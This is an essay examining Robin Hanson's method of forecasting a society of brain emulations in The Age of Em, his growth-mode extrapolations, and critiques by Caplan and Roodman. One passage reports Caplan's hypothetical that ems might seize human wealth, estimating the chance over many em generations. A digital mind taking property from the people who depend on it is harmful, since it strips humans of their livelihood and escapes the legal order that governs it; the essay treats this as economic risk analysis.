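# Forecasting the social effects of one transformative technology with standard economics and sociology

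## The method and the forecast it produced

Over three decades, Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, has repeatedly asked what kind of society would follow if engineers could copy human minds into computers and put the copies to work. His fullest answer is *The Age of Em*, which Oxford University Press published in 2016. He wrote the book partly to prove that people can foresee the social effects of a technology that breaks with past trends. Many people believe that this is impossible, because humans have free will or because societies are unpredictable by nature, and that science fiction is the best anyone can do.

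The method is to assume that one very disruptive technology has arrived, apply the theories that specialists in many fields already accept, and describe the resulting world in as much detail as those theories allow. The book moves from theory-heavy subjects to data-heavy ones. It first uses physics and electrical engineering to estimate the size, speed and heat of an artificial mind. It then uses economics to derive wages and the shape of cities from those estimates, and sociology and psychology to describe how the artificial workers would live together.

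Standard theory here means results that most specialists in a field accept today. Hanson tries to add nothing to it, so that only his question is unusual, but the book also relies on some of his own ideas, including a pattern in past growth eras that he calls poorly understood. His aim still sets him apart from most earlier writers on copied minds, who described a heaven or a hell or argued over whether a copy would be conscious. He mainly asks what will happen rather than what should, though he hopes that policy advice will follow.

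Suppose a river town has a ferry, and its council is considering a bridge. An economist tells the council that if a toll-free road bridge opens beside the landing, the ferry will lose most of its passengers within a year and house prices on the far bank will rise. This is a conditional forecast, a claim about what happens if some assumption comes true, with no claim about whether or when it will. The assumption, with its stated properties (a road bridge, no toll, beside the landing), is the premise. The economist will probably start by supposing that the bridge opens and nothing else of note happens, with no recession and no subsidy for the ferry. That simplest case is the baseline scenario, and it gives everyone a common starting point for asking what a subsidy would change. The forecast is wrong if the bridge opens and the ferry stays full, but not if the council simply drops the bridge.

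*The Age of Em* is one long conditional forecast. Hanson presents its world as a baseline and expects the real future to be stranger. He told John Horgan, in *When Simulations Replace Reality*, that other people could do the same for other technologies. Since nobody knows which will arrive, he would have them define many scenarios, work out each one, and leave the odds to betting markets. If the future matters enough for a hundred such books, he reasoned, then any scenario with at least a one per cent chance deserves a book. By that standard, a scenario can deserve a book even if it is very unlikely to come true.

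### What an emulation is

A brain emulation, or em, is a computer model of a particular human brain that behaves much as the original person would. To make one, technicians would scan a brain finely enough to record each cell's features and connections, then build a model that processes signals in accordance with them. If the model is good enough, people could talk to it and persuade it to do a job.

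In *If Uploads Come First* (1994), the essay that began the project, Hanson compared emulating a brain to moving old software onto a new computer. Suppose a firm depends on a program that runs only on an obsolete machine. Its programmers can study what the program does and write a new one from scratch, or they can write an emulator, which makes the new machine behave like the old one, and run the old program unchanged. To write the emulator, they need to understand the old machine but not how the program works. Brain cells correspond to the old machine, and the person's mind to the program. Designing artificial intelligence directly corresponds to writing a new program.

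So the engineers can skip the hardest part, understanding how a brain thinks, but Hanson lists three technologies they still need: cheap computers, brain scans with enough spatial and chemical resolution, and models of how every kind of brain cell turns incoming signals into outgoing ones. None was good enough when he spoke to Horgan. In his IEEE Spectrum essay *Economics Of The Singularity*, written between the first sketch and the book, he expected the cell models to take longest, since computers and scanners were already improving steadily. He thought all three would probably be ready within about a century.

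Hanson argues from physics that good enough cell models exist. Each small part of a brain interacts only with its surroundings and has a limited number of states, and brains keep working through small disturbances, so a model that gets each part roughly right should get the whole person roughly right. He admits that this argument doesn't show how hard such a model is to find. A more recent survey, Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer*, gives a slightly different list of requirements, with recordings of brain activity as a separate item. Its author thinks the first emulations of fruit flies or fish larvae could arrive within years, and that emulating mice and humans would take an enormous investment.

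Hanson mostly sets aside the question of whether an em would feel anything. An accurate model must act as if it feels, and that behaviour is enough for analysing the labour market.

The first of two differences between an em and a human employee is that an em can be copied. Today a firm that wants another lawyer must find someone who has grown up and gone through law school. A firm that employs an em lawyer can buy more hardware and load a copy, which remembers the same childhood, training and agreement to take the job, and starts to diverge from the original only once it is loaded. The cost of a skilled worker therefore falls towards the cost of the hardware. In the IEEE Spectrum essay, Hanson guessed that the first emulation might cost many billions of dollars, the first copy of it millions, and the millionth copy thousands or less. Employers also need to train only a few candidates, and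 can then copy the best.

The other property is speed. The same model thinks faster on faster hardware, at a roughly proportional cost. The book considers speeds from a million times slower than a human to a million times faster, with the typical em running about a thousand times faster. Applying ordinary physics to these speeds produces some of the forecast's odd details. An em with a robotic body needs limbs that can keep up with its thoughts, so its body must shrink in proportion to its speed. At 260 times human speed, the example Hanson used in 1994, the body would be about 7 millimetres tall. At a thousand times human speed, it would be 2 millimetres tall, the figure given in the 2016 book.

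### From the essay to the book

Hanson published the 1994 essay in the magazine *Extropy*, after nine years as a researcher in artificial intelligence. That work gave him the impression that designing intelligence from scratch might be one of the hardest tasks engineers ever face. This led to the premise in the title, that computers would match the brain in raw power and neuroscientists would learn to model small pieces of brain while programmers still had no idea how to write a mind.

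The central argument concerns a contract lawyer who has become an upload, the essay's word for an em. Someone offers to pay for a copy of her. The copy would start with no possessions and might owe the price of its own hardware, but it could earn a lawyer's wage from the first day. If she expects that wage to cover the loan and leave the copy a life worth living, she may well agree, and the same reasoning applies to each further copy. Even if most uploads refuse, the few who accept keep copying themselves until pay for contract law falls to about the lowest wage any of them will work for. By then there are more contract lawyers than ever, a large share of them are copies of her, and many of the previous lawyers have lost their jobs.

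Hanson concluded that uploads would change values as well as wages, because natural selection would again act on human motives quickly enough to matter. Human populations change slowly, since children take decades to raise. Uploads could multiply as fast as factories could build hardware and investors could lend money, and the ones who multiplied most would be capable people who accept low pay and value life even when it is hard or short. Within a few rounds of copying, most uploads would share their attitudes.

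The essay mixes forecast with recommendation more freely than the book does. Hanson argued that total wealth would rise even as wages fell, so governments would do better to tax uploads and compensate the losers than to ban copying. He warned that delay would make the change more sudden and more unequal. He also advised readers to diversify by holding shares and property, and even by selling fractions of their future wages, so that a collapse in the price of labour would not ruin them.

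The later work developed parts of this sketch. In 2001, Hanson's *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence* modelled how any machine able to replace human labour would affect wages and growth, whether or not it was an emulated brain. The IEEE Spectrum essay compared the change with the arrival of farming and industry. By 2016 Hanson had extended the reasoning to a whole society.

### The world of *The Age of Em*

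The book places the em era within roughly the next hundred years. Most ems descend from the thousand or so people best suited to em jobs. Hanson told Horgan "a few hundred", so the number is an order-of-magnitude estimate at best. Competition selects for very able and focused workaholics, whom Hanson considers comparable to Olympic medallists or heads of state. The copies of one original form a copy clan, which looks after its members, polices their behaviour and is legally responsible for what they do. At any given moment most ems are spurs, copies that split off to do a task lasting a few hours and then end or retire to a much slower speed.

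Ems earn near the subsistence wage, just enough to cover what keeps them running, mainly hardware, energy, cooling and rent for space. Most work hard for at least half their waking hours. But they are not hungry, cold or ill, because the great majority live and work in very high-quality virtual reality, and Hanson expects most of them to think it good to be an em.

Many billions of ems, perhaps trillions, crowd into a few tall, hot cities. Racks of computers fill about half of each city's volume, and pipes for cooling and transport fill the rest. One reason for the crowding is that colleagues need to be close together to talk without long delays. To a mind that runs a thousand times faster than ours, a delay of a tenth of a second on a long-distance call feels like 100 seconds.

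Output doubles about once a month, or faster, mainly because the number of ems grows and less because of new inventions. Twelve doublings in a year would multiply the economy about four thousand times. But the typical em experiences a month as roughly eighty years, so the world looks more stable to it than ours does to us. Hanson thinks the era may last only a calendar year or two before something stranger replaces it, which the typical em would experience as one or two thousand years.

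Ordinary humans live far from the em cities, and most are comfortably retired on their investments in the em economy. As a group they grow richer, but their share of wealth and influence shrinks. Their comfort depends on owning assets before wages fall, which was the point of the 1994 advice.

Hanson called his conclusions tentative and many of his guesses weak. The book puts the chance that its analysis will be useful at 30 per cent or more if the key assumptions hold, and at 5 per cent or more without that condition. His later blog post, *Why Age of Em Will Happen*, repeats this passage but raises the second figure to 80 per cent and offers bets. He would bet that some time after ems become as cheap as a median human worker, they will earn more than some share of world income, and that the book will then be "a useful guide". He gave no values for the length of time, D, or the share, X,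 which a bettor would want specified, so the prediction is looser than the 80 per cent figure suggests.

### Language models took the lead

Language models, which engineers train on large bodies of text without scanning anybody's brain, took the lead that Hanson had expected ems to have. Misha Belkin's *Lena, or the road not taken* describes machine learning and brain measurement as two technologies that a sensible futurist would once have bet against. Only machine learning has since produced digital intelligence. A language model that acts on tasks is a copyable AI agent, a trained system that can run as many identical copies for the price of the computing power. It closely resembles an em in that respect, but it has no childhood to remember and no human original, and it is much less obvious how far the resemblance goes beyond copying.

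Hanson offered his forecasts only on condition that emulations came, so it is unclear whether AI arriving first discredits them. His first essay contains conflicting passages on this. In one, he wrote that once human-level AI became competitive, the upload era would be over and many of its consequences might no longer apply. But in a footnote to his financial advice, he wrote that readers should prepare in just the same way for the possibility that AI came before uploads. At least one of his conclusions, then, did not depend on emulating brains. The remaining question is which other forecasts require only a worker that is cheap to copy, and so also apply to AI agents, and which require a scanned human being.

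## Choosing one change and holding everything else fixed

Sorting the forecasts that way requires retracing how Hanson derived them, starting with his choice of premise. Few technologies make good premises. A forecaster who changes one thing and ignores everything else will get the rest wrong, so the change should have an effect large enough to outweigh those errors. A new bridge will probably affect a ferry's business more than anything else that happens that year, whereas the effect of repainting the ferry would be too small to separate from those of the weather and the price of fuel.

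It also helps if the technology arrives suddenly. If it spreads over forty years, laws, tastes and rival technologies change alongside it, and there is no clean before and after to compare. Hanson thought ems would arrive suddenly because, as he wrote in George Mason University's 2015 funding proposal *AI As Software Broad Analysis*, a partial or near emulation has far less economic value than a complete one. A spelling checker is useful although it does only a small part of an editor's job, but a brain model that gets half of a lawyer's cells wrong probably can't practise any law.

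Finally, a forecaster needs to know a technology's definite properties to apply theory to it. If economists know only that machines will become "superintelligent", they don't know what one will cost, what it will want or how many there will be. For an em there are at least rough answers, since its cost depends on its hardware and speed, and it wants what the scanned person wanted. In the proposal, Hanson listed three routes to human-level AI: emulation, a steady accumulation of software tools, and a breakthrough in the design of minds. The breakthrough would be the hardest to use as a premise, since its properties depend on an idea nobody has had yet.

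Emulation is an appealing case to forecast in large part because ems would have human psychology. Hanson expects almost all ems to stay near the range of human variation, so he can apply findings about how people tire, learn, trust and quarrel. For most other artificial workers, he could use physics and economics but very little psychology.

### Comparing two equilibria

Economists call the next step comparative statics. They first find the equilibrium under the old conditions. In a market, this is the price at which buyers want exactly as much as sellers offer. They then change one condition, find the new equilibrium and compare the two.

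Suppose that across the river from the ferry town, buyers want 1,000 − 2*p* houses at a price of *p* thousand dollars, and sellers offer 400 + *p*. These quantities are equal at a price of $200,000, with 600 houses. The bridge then makes the far bank more convenient, and buyers want 1,150 − 2*p* houses. If nothing else changes, the quantities are now equal at $250,000, with 650 houses, so the economist forecasts that the bridge will raise prices by a quarter.

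But builders need time to put up the extra fifty houses. Until they do, only 600 are for sale, and the price rises to 275, where only 600 buyers remain. The comparison of 200 with 250 is correct, but it leaves out the peak price of 275 that a family buying in the first year would have to pay.

*The Age of Em* has the same gap on a larger scale. Hanson explained in the George Mason University proposal that he had concentrated on what comes after the transition because a jerky, disruptive transition is especially hard to forecast. A sudden arrival therefore gives a clean comparison but makes the adjustment harder to describe. This matters more for ems than for houses, because Hanson thinks the em era may last only a year or two. If courts, building sites and power companies take that long to adjust, the era may end before the new equilibrium is reached.

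Bryan Caplan, another economist at George Mason, criticised the book in several posts on Econlib (2016). In the longest, he argued that zoning alone could stop the em economy from growing as fast as Hanson expects, and that even the friendliest governments hinder technologies that threaten people in power. Any essential task that ems do badly would fall to humans working at human speed. Caplan expected the reply that ems would settle wherever the rules suit them best, but he doubted that any place's rules would suit them well enough.

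Caplan also questioned whether property law would hold. Hanson hopes that ems will leave human wealth alone because they depend on the same legal and financial systems. In his Econlib critique, Caplan supposed that each em generation has only a 0.5 per cent chance of seizing that wealth. Over a hundred generations, which he in effect fits into one calendar year, the chance is 1 − 0.995¹⁰⁰, or about 40 per cent. If ems run a thousand times faster than humans and a generation lasts 25 em years, only forty generations fit into a calendar year, and the chance is about 18 per cent. Caplan made up the 0.5 per cent, so neither result is an estimate. But even a small risk per em year would be serious for a human retiree, because a thousand em years would pass in each calendar year.

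Other technologies may change too, including some that the premise makes likely. Tom West, a reader who commented on the same post, couldn't imagine engineers emulating a whole brain without learning enough to alter it, for instance by removing self-awareness. Hanson replied that nobody knows of a self-awareness part that could be removed with the rest still working. West agreed, but pointed out that nobody can emulate a brain yet either, and that engineers who could would have endless copies to experiment on. West's argument seems stronger. The first ems might well be unaltered people, since nobody needs to understand a mind to emulate it, but that is a weak reason to expect much later versions to be unaltered.

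### The Lucas critique

Even if nothing else changed, the forecaster would have to rely on relations measured before the change. In his 1976 paper *Econometric Policy Evaluation*, the economist Robert Lucas explained why this can fail, using the statistical models that governments relied on to predict the effects of their policies. Economists had fitted those models to data on how people behaved under past policies. When a government changes its policy, people revise their expectations and plans, so the fitted relations may no longer hold.

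The usual example is inflation. For many years, unemployment tended to be lower when inflation was higher, so it looked as if a government could create jobs by letting prices rise faster. But the extra jobs disappear once workers and firms come to expect the inflation and build it into wages and prices. Economists had measured *b*, the number of jobs that one more point of inflation brings, under the old policy, but they needed its value under the new one.

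Lucas's remedy was to base forecasts on things the policy doesn't change, chiefly what people want and what technology allows, and to work out from these how people would behave under the new policy. Forecasting is harder with ems because the premise changes what technology allows. The forecaster can still rely on what people want, which is another reason for Hanson to prefer copied humans to invented minds.

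Caplan's criticism includes a good example of the problem, although he doesn't mention Lucas. Hanson observed that employers in advanced industries almost never punish workers with physical pain, and inferred that pain is rarely a useful way to motivate ems. Caplan replied that today's employers avoid it because their workers would quit. Stalin's Soviet Union and Nazi Germany used pain freely on forced labourers, who faced death if they quit, and even Stalin's nuclear scientists worked in fear of execution. Hanson's evidence comes from workers who are free to leave, so it applies to ems only if they are free to leave too, and the technology of emulation doesn't determine whether they will be.

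### Sorting theories by how exposed they are

Some theories depend less than others on the circumstances in which people tested them. The table runs from the least exposed to the most.

| Kind of theory | What must stay the same | Use in *The Age of Em* |
|---|---|---|
| Competition and selection | Workers differ, and employers copy the more profitable ones more often | A few clans fill most jobs |
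| Supply and demand | Buyers prefer cheaper labour, and new suppliers can enter | Pay falls towards the cost of hardware |
| Game theory | Agents have goals and anticipate one another | Clans police their members to protect a shared reputation |
| Experimental psychology | The em's brain works as the original's did | Ems tire and need rest |
| Survey correlations and measured habits | The whole setting in which researchers took the measurements | Poor ems hold more conservative values |

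Hanson's own ranking is similar. He told the podcast host David Wright, in *Robin Hanson on Distant Futures and Aliens*, that competition is among the most robust tools for predicting strange worlds, because organisms competed for billions of years before any of them could plan. He put decision theory next, which describes how an agent with goals and uncertain beliefs should choose, and then game theory, for agents that can also think about each other's plans. He placed ways of coordinating, such as law and organisations, after those. He was talking about distant descendants and aliens as well as ems, and he warned that the range of possible minds is enormous and that they need not be like ours.

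Even supply and demand analysis is more reliable for the direction of a change than for its size, and a law against copying would block the entry of new suppliers. The inference about conservative values is much weaker. Hanson starts from surveys in which people in poor nations value tradition, religion and hard work more, and reasons that ems, being poor, may do the same. According to Caplan, income and conservatism are hardly correlated today, since richer people tend to be more liberal on social questions and more conservative on economic ones. Ems also have little in common with poor farmers besides low pay, since they live in splendid virtual reality among others who earn as little as they do.

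Most of the book's details mix robust and exposed theories. An example is an inference about work breaks, quoted in Slate Star Codex's *Book Review*. Mental performance falls by about 0.1 per cent per minute of work and recovers by about 1 per cent per minute of rest, so people need to spend roughly a tenth of the working day on breaks, with not much more than an hour or two between them. Hanson concludes that many em tasks will take about an hour and many spurs will last about as long. For a typical em, that hour takes less than four seconds of clock time.

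An accurate copy of a human brain should tire at the same rate as the original. Human workers need a tenth of the day for breaks because they have to carry on afterwards, but an employer of ems can end a tired spur and load a rested copy. The best length for a task therefore depends on how long the fresh copy needs to pick up the job. If it needs *b* minutes, then over a task of *T* minutes the employer loses about *b*/*T* of the time to briefing and, on average, 0.0005*T* of the output to fatigue. The total loss is smallest when *T* is the square root of 2,000*b*. With a two-minute briefing, the best task lasts about 63 minutes, very close to Hanson's hour. With a ten-minute briefing it lasts well over two hours, and with a six-second one about a quarter of an hour. Hanson's figure may turn out right, but the human need for breaks isn't enough to establish it.

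Hanson's other inference is that the vast majority of working ems will be near their most productive age. The passage in *Book Review* lists the ages at which artists do their best work: 46 to 52 for experimental painters, 24 to 34 for conceptual painters, 38 to 50 for experimental novelists and 29 to 40 for conceptual novelists. The inference would hold even if all these ages were wrong, because an employer who can load a worker as she was at any age will load her at her best. The ages come from people with ageing bodies and ordinary careers, and Hanson doesn't apply them unchanged to ems. He puts the em peak somewhere between 50 years and a few centuries of experience.

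### Who would be copied

Caplan thinks the trouble starts earlier, with the question of which people get emulated. Hanson asked him to rank the book against what tenured social scientists would produce if given the same task. On Econlib, Caplan put it at the 99th percentile or higher for number of forecasts, but at the 20th for accuracy relative to simple standard theories, because, he argued, the whole analysis depends on who gets emulated and there is no simple standard theory of that. He expects employers to copy the most robot-like people they can find, humble workaholics with hardly any personal life, and to treat them as slaves. If so, he reckons, at least 90 per cent of the book's details are wrong.

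The objection also weakens the case for using human psychology to predict how ems would behave. Psychologists and sociologists mostly study ordinary people, but Hanson says most ems descend from about a thousand very unusual people, so a finding that holds for humans on average can be false for all of them.

Hanson defends social science partly by asking critics, as he asked Caplan, to compare him with other experts who attempt the same forecast. He also told Wright that competition and the theories built on it should hold even where facts about human nature don't. But he conceded to Wright that the industrial revolution would have been very hard to foresee a thousand years ago, which should make anyone cautious about forecasting the distant future.

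This answers only part of Caplan's objection. Selection implies that employers will copy whoever brings them the most profit, but whether those people are docile or proud and ambitious depends on the jobs, the law and how much bargaining power the scanned people have. Some conclusions hold either way, as Hanson's replies to readers on Econlib show. He wrote that ems cost money to run whether or not anyone pays them, so the cost of hardware matters as much in a slave economy as in a free one. He added that owners may find ems hard to control, much as stockholders have limited control over public companies. But forecasts about how ems spend their leisure or choose their friends do depend on what the ems are like, so Caplan's objection still applies to those forecasts.

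### Trying the method on ordinary software

If the method works only for ems, it is of little use in a world where language models came first. Hanson had already planned to apply it elsewhere. In a George Mason University proposal addressed to the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from AI, in May 2015, he asked for three years to study a world in which human-level AI comes from the steady accumulation of software tools, with no single firm or government in control.

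The premise was that AI software would cost as much, and be worth as much, as past experience with software suggests. In the first year he would collect models of what it costs to write, test and adapt programs, and of how much programmers and their tools vary in productivity. In the second he would use those models to describe near-human AI and combine them with standard economics. In the third he would publish the results, possibly as a book, and compare them with his forecasts for ems.

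Under this premise, the technology does not arrive suddenly, because software far below the human level already earns money. Hanson expected a gradual transition to be easier to forecast, so he planned to study the years before and during the change as well as the outcome. But a gradual transition also gives everything else time to change. One reader of his announcement noticed a further difficulty. As software improves, it turns from equipment that workers use into a kind of labour, so a model that treats equipment and labour separately would need some way to handle the mixture.

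Open Philanthropy, which gives away money from the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, agreed to fund the work. Its *George Mason University — Research into Future Artificial Intelligence Scenarios* (2016) puts the grant at $277,435, including a later addition to cover Hanson's teaching, and says the funder hoped for a book. Open Philanthropy's main worry was that, in hindsight, the scenario might seem to have been predictably very unlikely, for example because advanced AI differed greatly from other software. In *AI As Software Grant*, Hanson asked anyone who expected such a difference to describe it in terms that software engineers or economists would recognise, and promised to try to extend his models to cover the most common answers.

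The book doesn't seem to have appeared. The nearest published result is probably *Testing the Automation Revolution Hypothesis* (Scholl and Hanson, 2019), though it is unclear whether the grant paid for it. The paper fits a suggestion Hanson made to AI Impacts, a research group, to track the automation of US jobs as a possible sign of AI progress.

Scholl and Hanson used 1,505 expert reports on how automated 832 kinds of US job were between 1999 and 2019. They tried to predict the reported levels of automation from other job features in O*NET, a US database of occupations. Pay, employment and two existing measures of vulnerability to automation accounted for about 15 per cent of the variation. The best 25 O*NET features accounted for about 55 per cent, and the strongest was whether equipment speed sets the pace of work. The best predictors stayed the same for twenty years, and the average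 reported level of automation didn't change significantly. In his post *Automation*, Hanson admitted that the experts' standards might have drifted, in which case automation could have risen a great deal unnoticed. In a note from May 2025 on a later post, *No Recent Automation Revolution*, he reports Scholl's finding that five more years of data change little.

Most of this study of past automation has no bearing on a world of software workers, but Scholl and Hanson draw one conclusion about the future. Since jobs that became more automated didn't on average lose pay or employment, they suggest that workers have little to fear if an automation revolution does come. This is the kind of inference Lucas warned against, because they measured the relation over two decades when, by their own account, no such revolution took place. In *The Age of Em*, Hanson considers machines that can do the whole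 job, and he expects ordinary humans to lose the ability to earn wages. His argument from supply and demand is a better guide to that case than the correlation.

Other economists have shown that the method can be applied without assuming scanned brains. Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, review what growth theory implies for an economy that AI transforms. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, treat production as a set of tasks and use the record of past automation to judge what AI will do. They find that the productivity of capital grew at least five percentage points a year faster than labour productivity and general efficiency combined, though the paper is a draft and they expect its numbers to change. On their account, the gains from automation have come mainly from giving tasks to machines that improve quickly. Autor and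 Thompson (2026), in *Beyond Job Displacement*, ask what happens to the value of human expertise in scenarios that range from gradual automation to the complete obsolescence of human labour.

All three works deal with growth or jobs, which an economist can analyse without knowing much about a machine's character. Hanson also wrote about romance, ritual and the swear words that ems might use. To apply the method to those subjects, a forecaster has to know what the workers are like, and Hanson could assume that ems were like us.

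## Estimating the date and speed of change from past growth eras

Economic theory can describe a society of artificial workers without giving the year it begins. Hanson used history to estimate the date and to make a separate estimate of the speed of change. *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (Hanson 1998) divides the human past into a few growth modes, long periods in which world output grows at a roughly constant rate and so keeps doubling in the same number of years. Growth in each mode was far faster than in the one before. Hanson then asked when the next mode would begin, and how fast it would be, if it resembled the earlier ones.

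### A record of two million years

Nobody measured world output before modern times, so the economic historian Brad De Long estimated it from population. For most of history, almost everyone lived close to subsistence. When people found a way to produce more, their numbers rose and output per person hardly changed, so population is a fair guide to the size of the economy. In a simple example from *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (Roodman 2020), four million people were alive in 10,000 BC and each lived on $400 a year at 1990 prices, so world output was $1.6 billion. To allow for changes in living standards, De Long estimated output per person from how fast the population was growing.

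When Hanson revised his paper in May 2000, he used De Long's series but replaced its oldest part, which gave population figures for three dates from a 1960 article. He substituted two newer figures, about ten thousand people in 2 million BC and about half a million in 750,000 BC, which left him with 54 data points. The hunter population grew from ten thousand to four million, a factor of 400, or about 8.6 doublings. Over 1.99 million years, that is one doubling every 230,000 years.

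Hanson also treated the growth of animal brains as the mode that came before human hunting. The largest brains doubled in size roughly every 34 million years over the last 550 million years. He acknowledged that growth in brain size isn't obviously growth in output.

### Two ways of joining the eras

The simplest model adds together economies that each grow at a constant rate. It works like two savings accounts, one with £1,000 that doubles every hundred years and one with £1 that doubles every ten. For several decades the total grows about as fast as the large account. The small account overtakes it after about 111 years, and before long the total doubles roughly every ten years, although neither account has changed its rate. In Hanson's model, a farming economy similarly grows unnoticed among the hunters, and an industrial one among the farmers.

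He chose the terms that gave the smallest squared errors in the logarithm of output, so that a 10 per cent error counts equally in every era. With four terms the average error is 1.8 per cent, and with three the fit is visibly worse. But one of the four, with a doubling time of 58 years, has no obvious counterpart in history. It seems only to make the transition from farming to industry gradual enough.

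Hanson therefore tried a formula that allows a transition to be gradual or abrupt without an extra term. Economists call it a constant-elasticity-of-substitution, or CES, form. If *x* is the old economy and *y* the new one, total output is

C(x, y, a) = (x^a + y^a)^(1/a)

When *a* is 1, the formula adds *x* and *y*. In general, the total grows at a weighted average of their growth rates, with a weight of y^a / (x^a + y^a) on the new economy. If *a* is large, that weight stays near zero until *y* has almost caught up with *x*, then quickly rises to nearly one. If *a* is small, the new economy has considerable weight while it is still tiny. As *a* approaches zero, both weights approach one half, so the formula averages the two growth rates and the transition never ends. Hanson describes this limit as the product of *x* and *y*, which would add the growth rates instead, but that transition would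 never end either.

A value above 1 means the two economies mostly substitute for each other, and a value below 1 means they complement each other. Hanson's best fit gives 2.4 for the arrival of farming and 0.094 for the arrival of industry. Farming had a weight of about 0.4 per cent when its economy was a tenth the size of the hunting economy, whereas industry had a weight of about 45 per cent when it was a tenth the size of the farming economy. Hanson found this reasonable because farmers and hunters competed for land and labour, while better farming released workers for industry and farms often adopted industrial technology.

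| Era | Doubling time (sum) | Begins to dominate (sum) | Doubling time (CES) | Begins to dominate (CES) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 230,000 years | 2 million BC | 224,000 years | 2 million BC |
| Farming | 860 years | 4700 BC | 909 years | 4856 BC |
| Unnamed | 58 years | 1730 | – | – |
| Industry | 15 years | 1903 | 6.3 years | 2020 |
| Average error | 1.8% | | 1.7% | |

Hanson preferred the CES fit, which has the same number of adjustable parameters as the other but a total squared error 8.5 per cent smaller. In that fit, however, the industrial economy doesn't overtake the old one until 2020, so much of what people would call industry must belong to the old mode. He tentatively suggested that the new mode is really the spread of knowledge through networks of specialists. The number of scientific journals has doubled about every 15 years since 1750, when world output still took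 around a century to double.

### How fast the next era would be

To estimate the speed of the next era, Hanson assumed that the next jump in growth rate would be about as large as an earlier one. In the CES fit, output doubles every 909 years under farming and every 6.3 years under industry, so growth became about 144 times faster. Another jump of that size would cut the doubling time to about 16 days, or 2.3 weeks. The jump from hunting to farming was larger, about 246 times, and would give 1.3 weeks. The jump from brains to hunting would give 2.1 weeks. Hanson called this estimate "remarkably precise". If output doubled every 2.3 weeks, the economy would grow several million-fold in a year.

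The other fit does not give a precise estimate, because its 58-year term splits the industrial revolution into two smaller jumps, of about fifteen-fold and fourfold. If the next jump is fourfold, the doubling time will fall from 15 years to about 4. A fifteen-fold jump would reduce it to 1 year, and jumps as large as the earlier ones would reduce it to 0.1 or 0.05 years. The average errors of the two fits differ by a tenth of a percentage point, but together the fits give doubling times from 1.3 weeks to 4 years. Someone who considers the 58-year term an artefact could merge the two small jumps into one of about 57-fold, which would give a doubling time of just over three months. Even a doubling time of 4 years means growth of 19 per cent a year.

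Hanson's own estimates varied within this range. His first announcement, *Long-Run Growth Trends* (1998), gave a doubling time between one month and four years, starting within the next 50 years or so. By May 2000 he wrote of a doubling time of weeks, starting in the next century. In the final version of December 2000, he wrote of days, but claimed only that the pattern "weakly suggests" such a growth mode. In *The Age of Em* the economy doubles about once a month or faster, which is slower than the CES fit implies and much faster than most of the figures from the sum. Hanson can also derive rapid growth from the cheap copying of workers, so the book doesn't rely on history alone.

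### When it would begin

Eras get shorter as growth gets faster, so Hanson measured their length in doublings rather than years. In the CES fit, the farming economy dominated from 4856 BC to 2020, or about 7.6 doublings. If the industrial economy also dominates for 7.6 doublings, at 6.3 years each, its era will last about 48 years and the next mode will take over around 2067. Using the hunting era's length of about 8.9 doublings instead gives 2075, and using the roughly 16 doublings of brain growth gives 2120.

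Another method counts how many doublings each era added to total world output. With this method, the CES fit dates the end of the industrial era to 1976 and 1996 from farming and hunting, and to 2072 from brain growth. The first two dates had already passed when Hanson published them, and they fall before 2020, when the industrial era properly begins in this fit. The sum of exponentials gives 1963, 2032 and 2066, or 2162 from brain growth.

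The record of past growth eras supports start dates spread across two centuries, so the forecast of a new growth mode "within the next century" summarizes them only loosely. In another 1998 essay, *Is a singularity just around the corner?*, Hanson used a model of saving and investment instead of past eras and estimated that the change was roughly a century and a half away.

Hanson tested the two fits by using only the data up to 1900 to forecast the twentieth century. The sum of exponentials forecast that world output would grow 35-fold by 2000, and in his series it grew 37-fold. The CES fit forecast only 22-fold growth, because it put the takeover by industry in 2060 instead of 2020. But it gave a doubling time of 6.4 years for the industrial mode, almost the same as the later estimate of 6.3. Hanson concluded that estimates of timing are less reliable than estimates of speed.

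This test was fairly easy because industry was well under way by 1900 and the models only had to follow it. Predicting a mode that hasn't started is harder. A forecaster in 1500 who knew only Hanson's CES figures for hunting and farming would have seen growth speed up by a factor of 246 between them. Another jump of that size would have implied a next doubling time of 3.7 years, about four or five times faster than the 15 to 20 years of recent decades. If farming had lasted as many doublings as hunting, it would have ended in about AD 3200, more than a thousand years too late. The forecaster would have been right to expect a dramatic change, and much closer on its speed than on its date.

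### Two transitions and a thin record

Hanson counts only two past transitions in world output and takes his third comparison from animal brains. Two cases are too few to show how widely such jumps in growth rate vary. They are also not independent, because both ratios use the doubling time of farming. If the farming economy doubled every 500 years, the first jump rises from 246 to 448 and the second falls from 144 to 79. The forecasts of the next doubling time then widen to a range of five days to four weeks.

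The prehistoric figures are also doubtful. Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, a technical paper for Open Philanthropy, checked the two that Hanson had substituted. The earlier one comes from genetic evidence about the group from which modern people descend, and other humans may have been alive at the time. The later one, from Kenneth Weiss, appears to contain an arithmetic error. Weiss multiplied an inhabited area by a population density and reported half a million people, but his numbers multiply to 9.65 million. When Roodman wrote to him, Weiss readily assumed that his paper contained an error. With the larger figure, the human population would have fallen by more than half between 750,000 BC and 10,000 BC, and the record would no longer show steady growth among hunters.

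Roodman went back to the figures from 1960 because he saw no clear improvement on them. They begin with 125,000 people in 1 million BC. The population then doubled five times in 990,000 years to reach four million, or about once every 200,000 years, which is close to Hanson's rate. Nobody knows whether either source is right, but switching between them would hardly change the extrapolation, so the choice of prehistoric source matters less than the choice between the two fits.

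De Long's estimates of output per person have a different weakness. He measured the relation between income and population growth from the early nineteenth century to about the Second World War, when many countries were escaping from subsistence, and applied it to the hundreds of thousands of years in which nobody had escaped. This is the problem Lucas described in reverse, since it applies a modern relation to a past that worked differently. Later historical estimates show income per person falling slightly between AD 1 and 1000 and then rising by 1500, whereas De Long's method gives a substantial rise in the first period and a small one in the second.

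De Long also multiplied growth between 1800 and 2000 by an extra factor of four to reflect better and more varied goods, but he didn't adjust earlier centuries. Roodman points out that goods also improved between 800 and 1800. Adjusting only the later period makes growth in the industrial era look faster relative to growth in the farming era.

One widely used population database gives an uncertainty of plus or minus 75 per cent for its AD 1 figures and 100 per cent for its 10,000 BC figures. With data that rough, average errors of 1.7 and 1.8 per cent give no reason to prefer one fit to the other.

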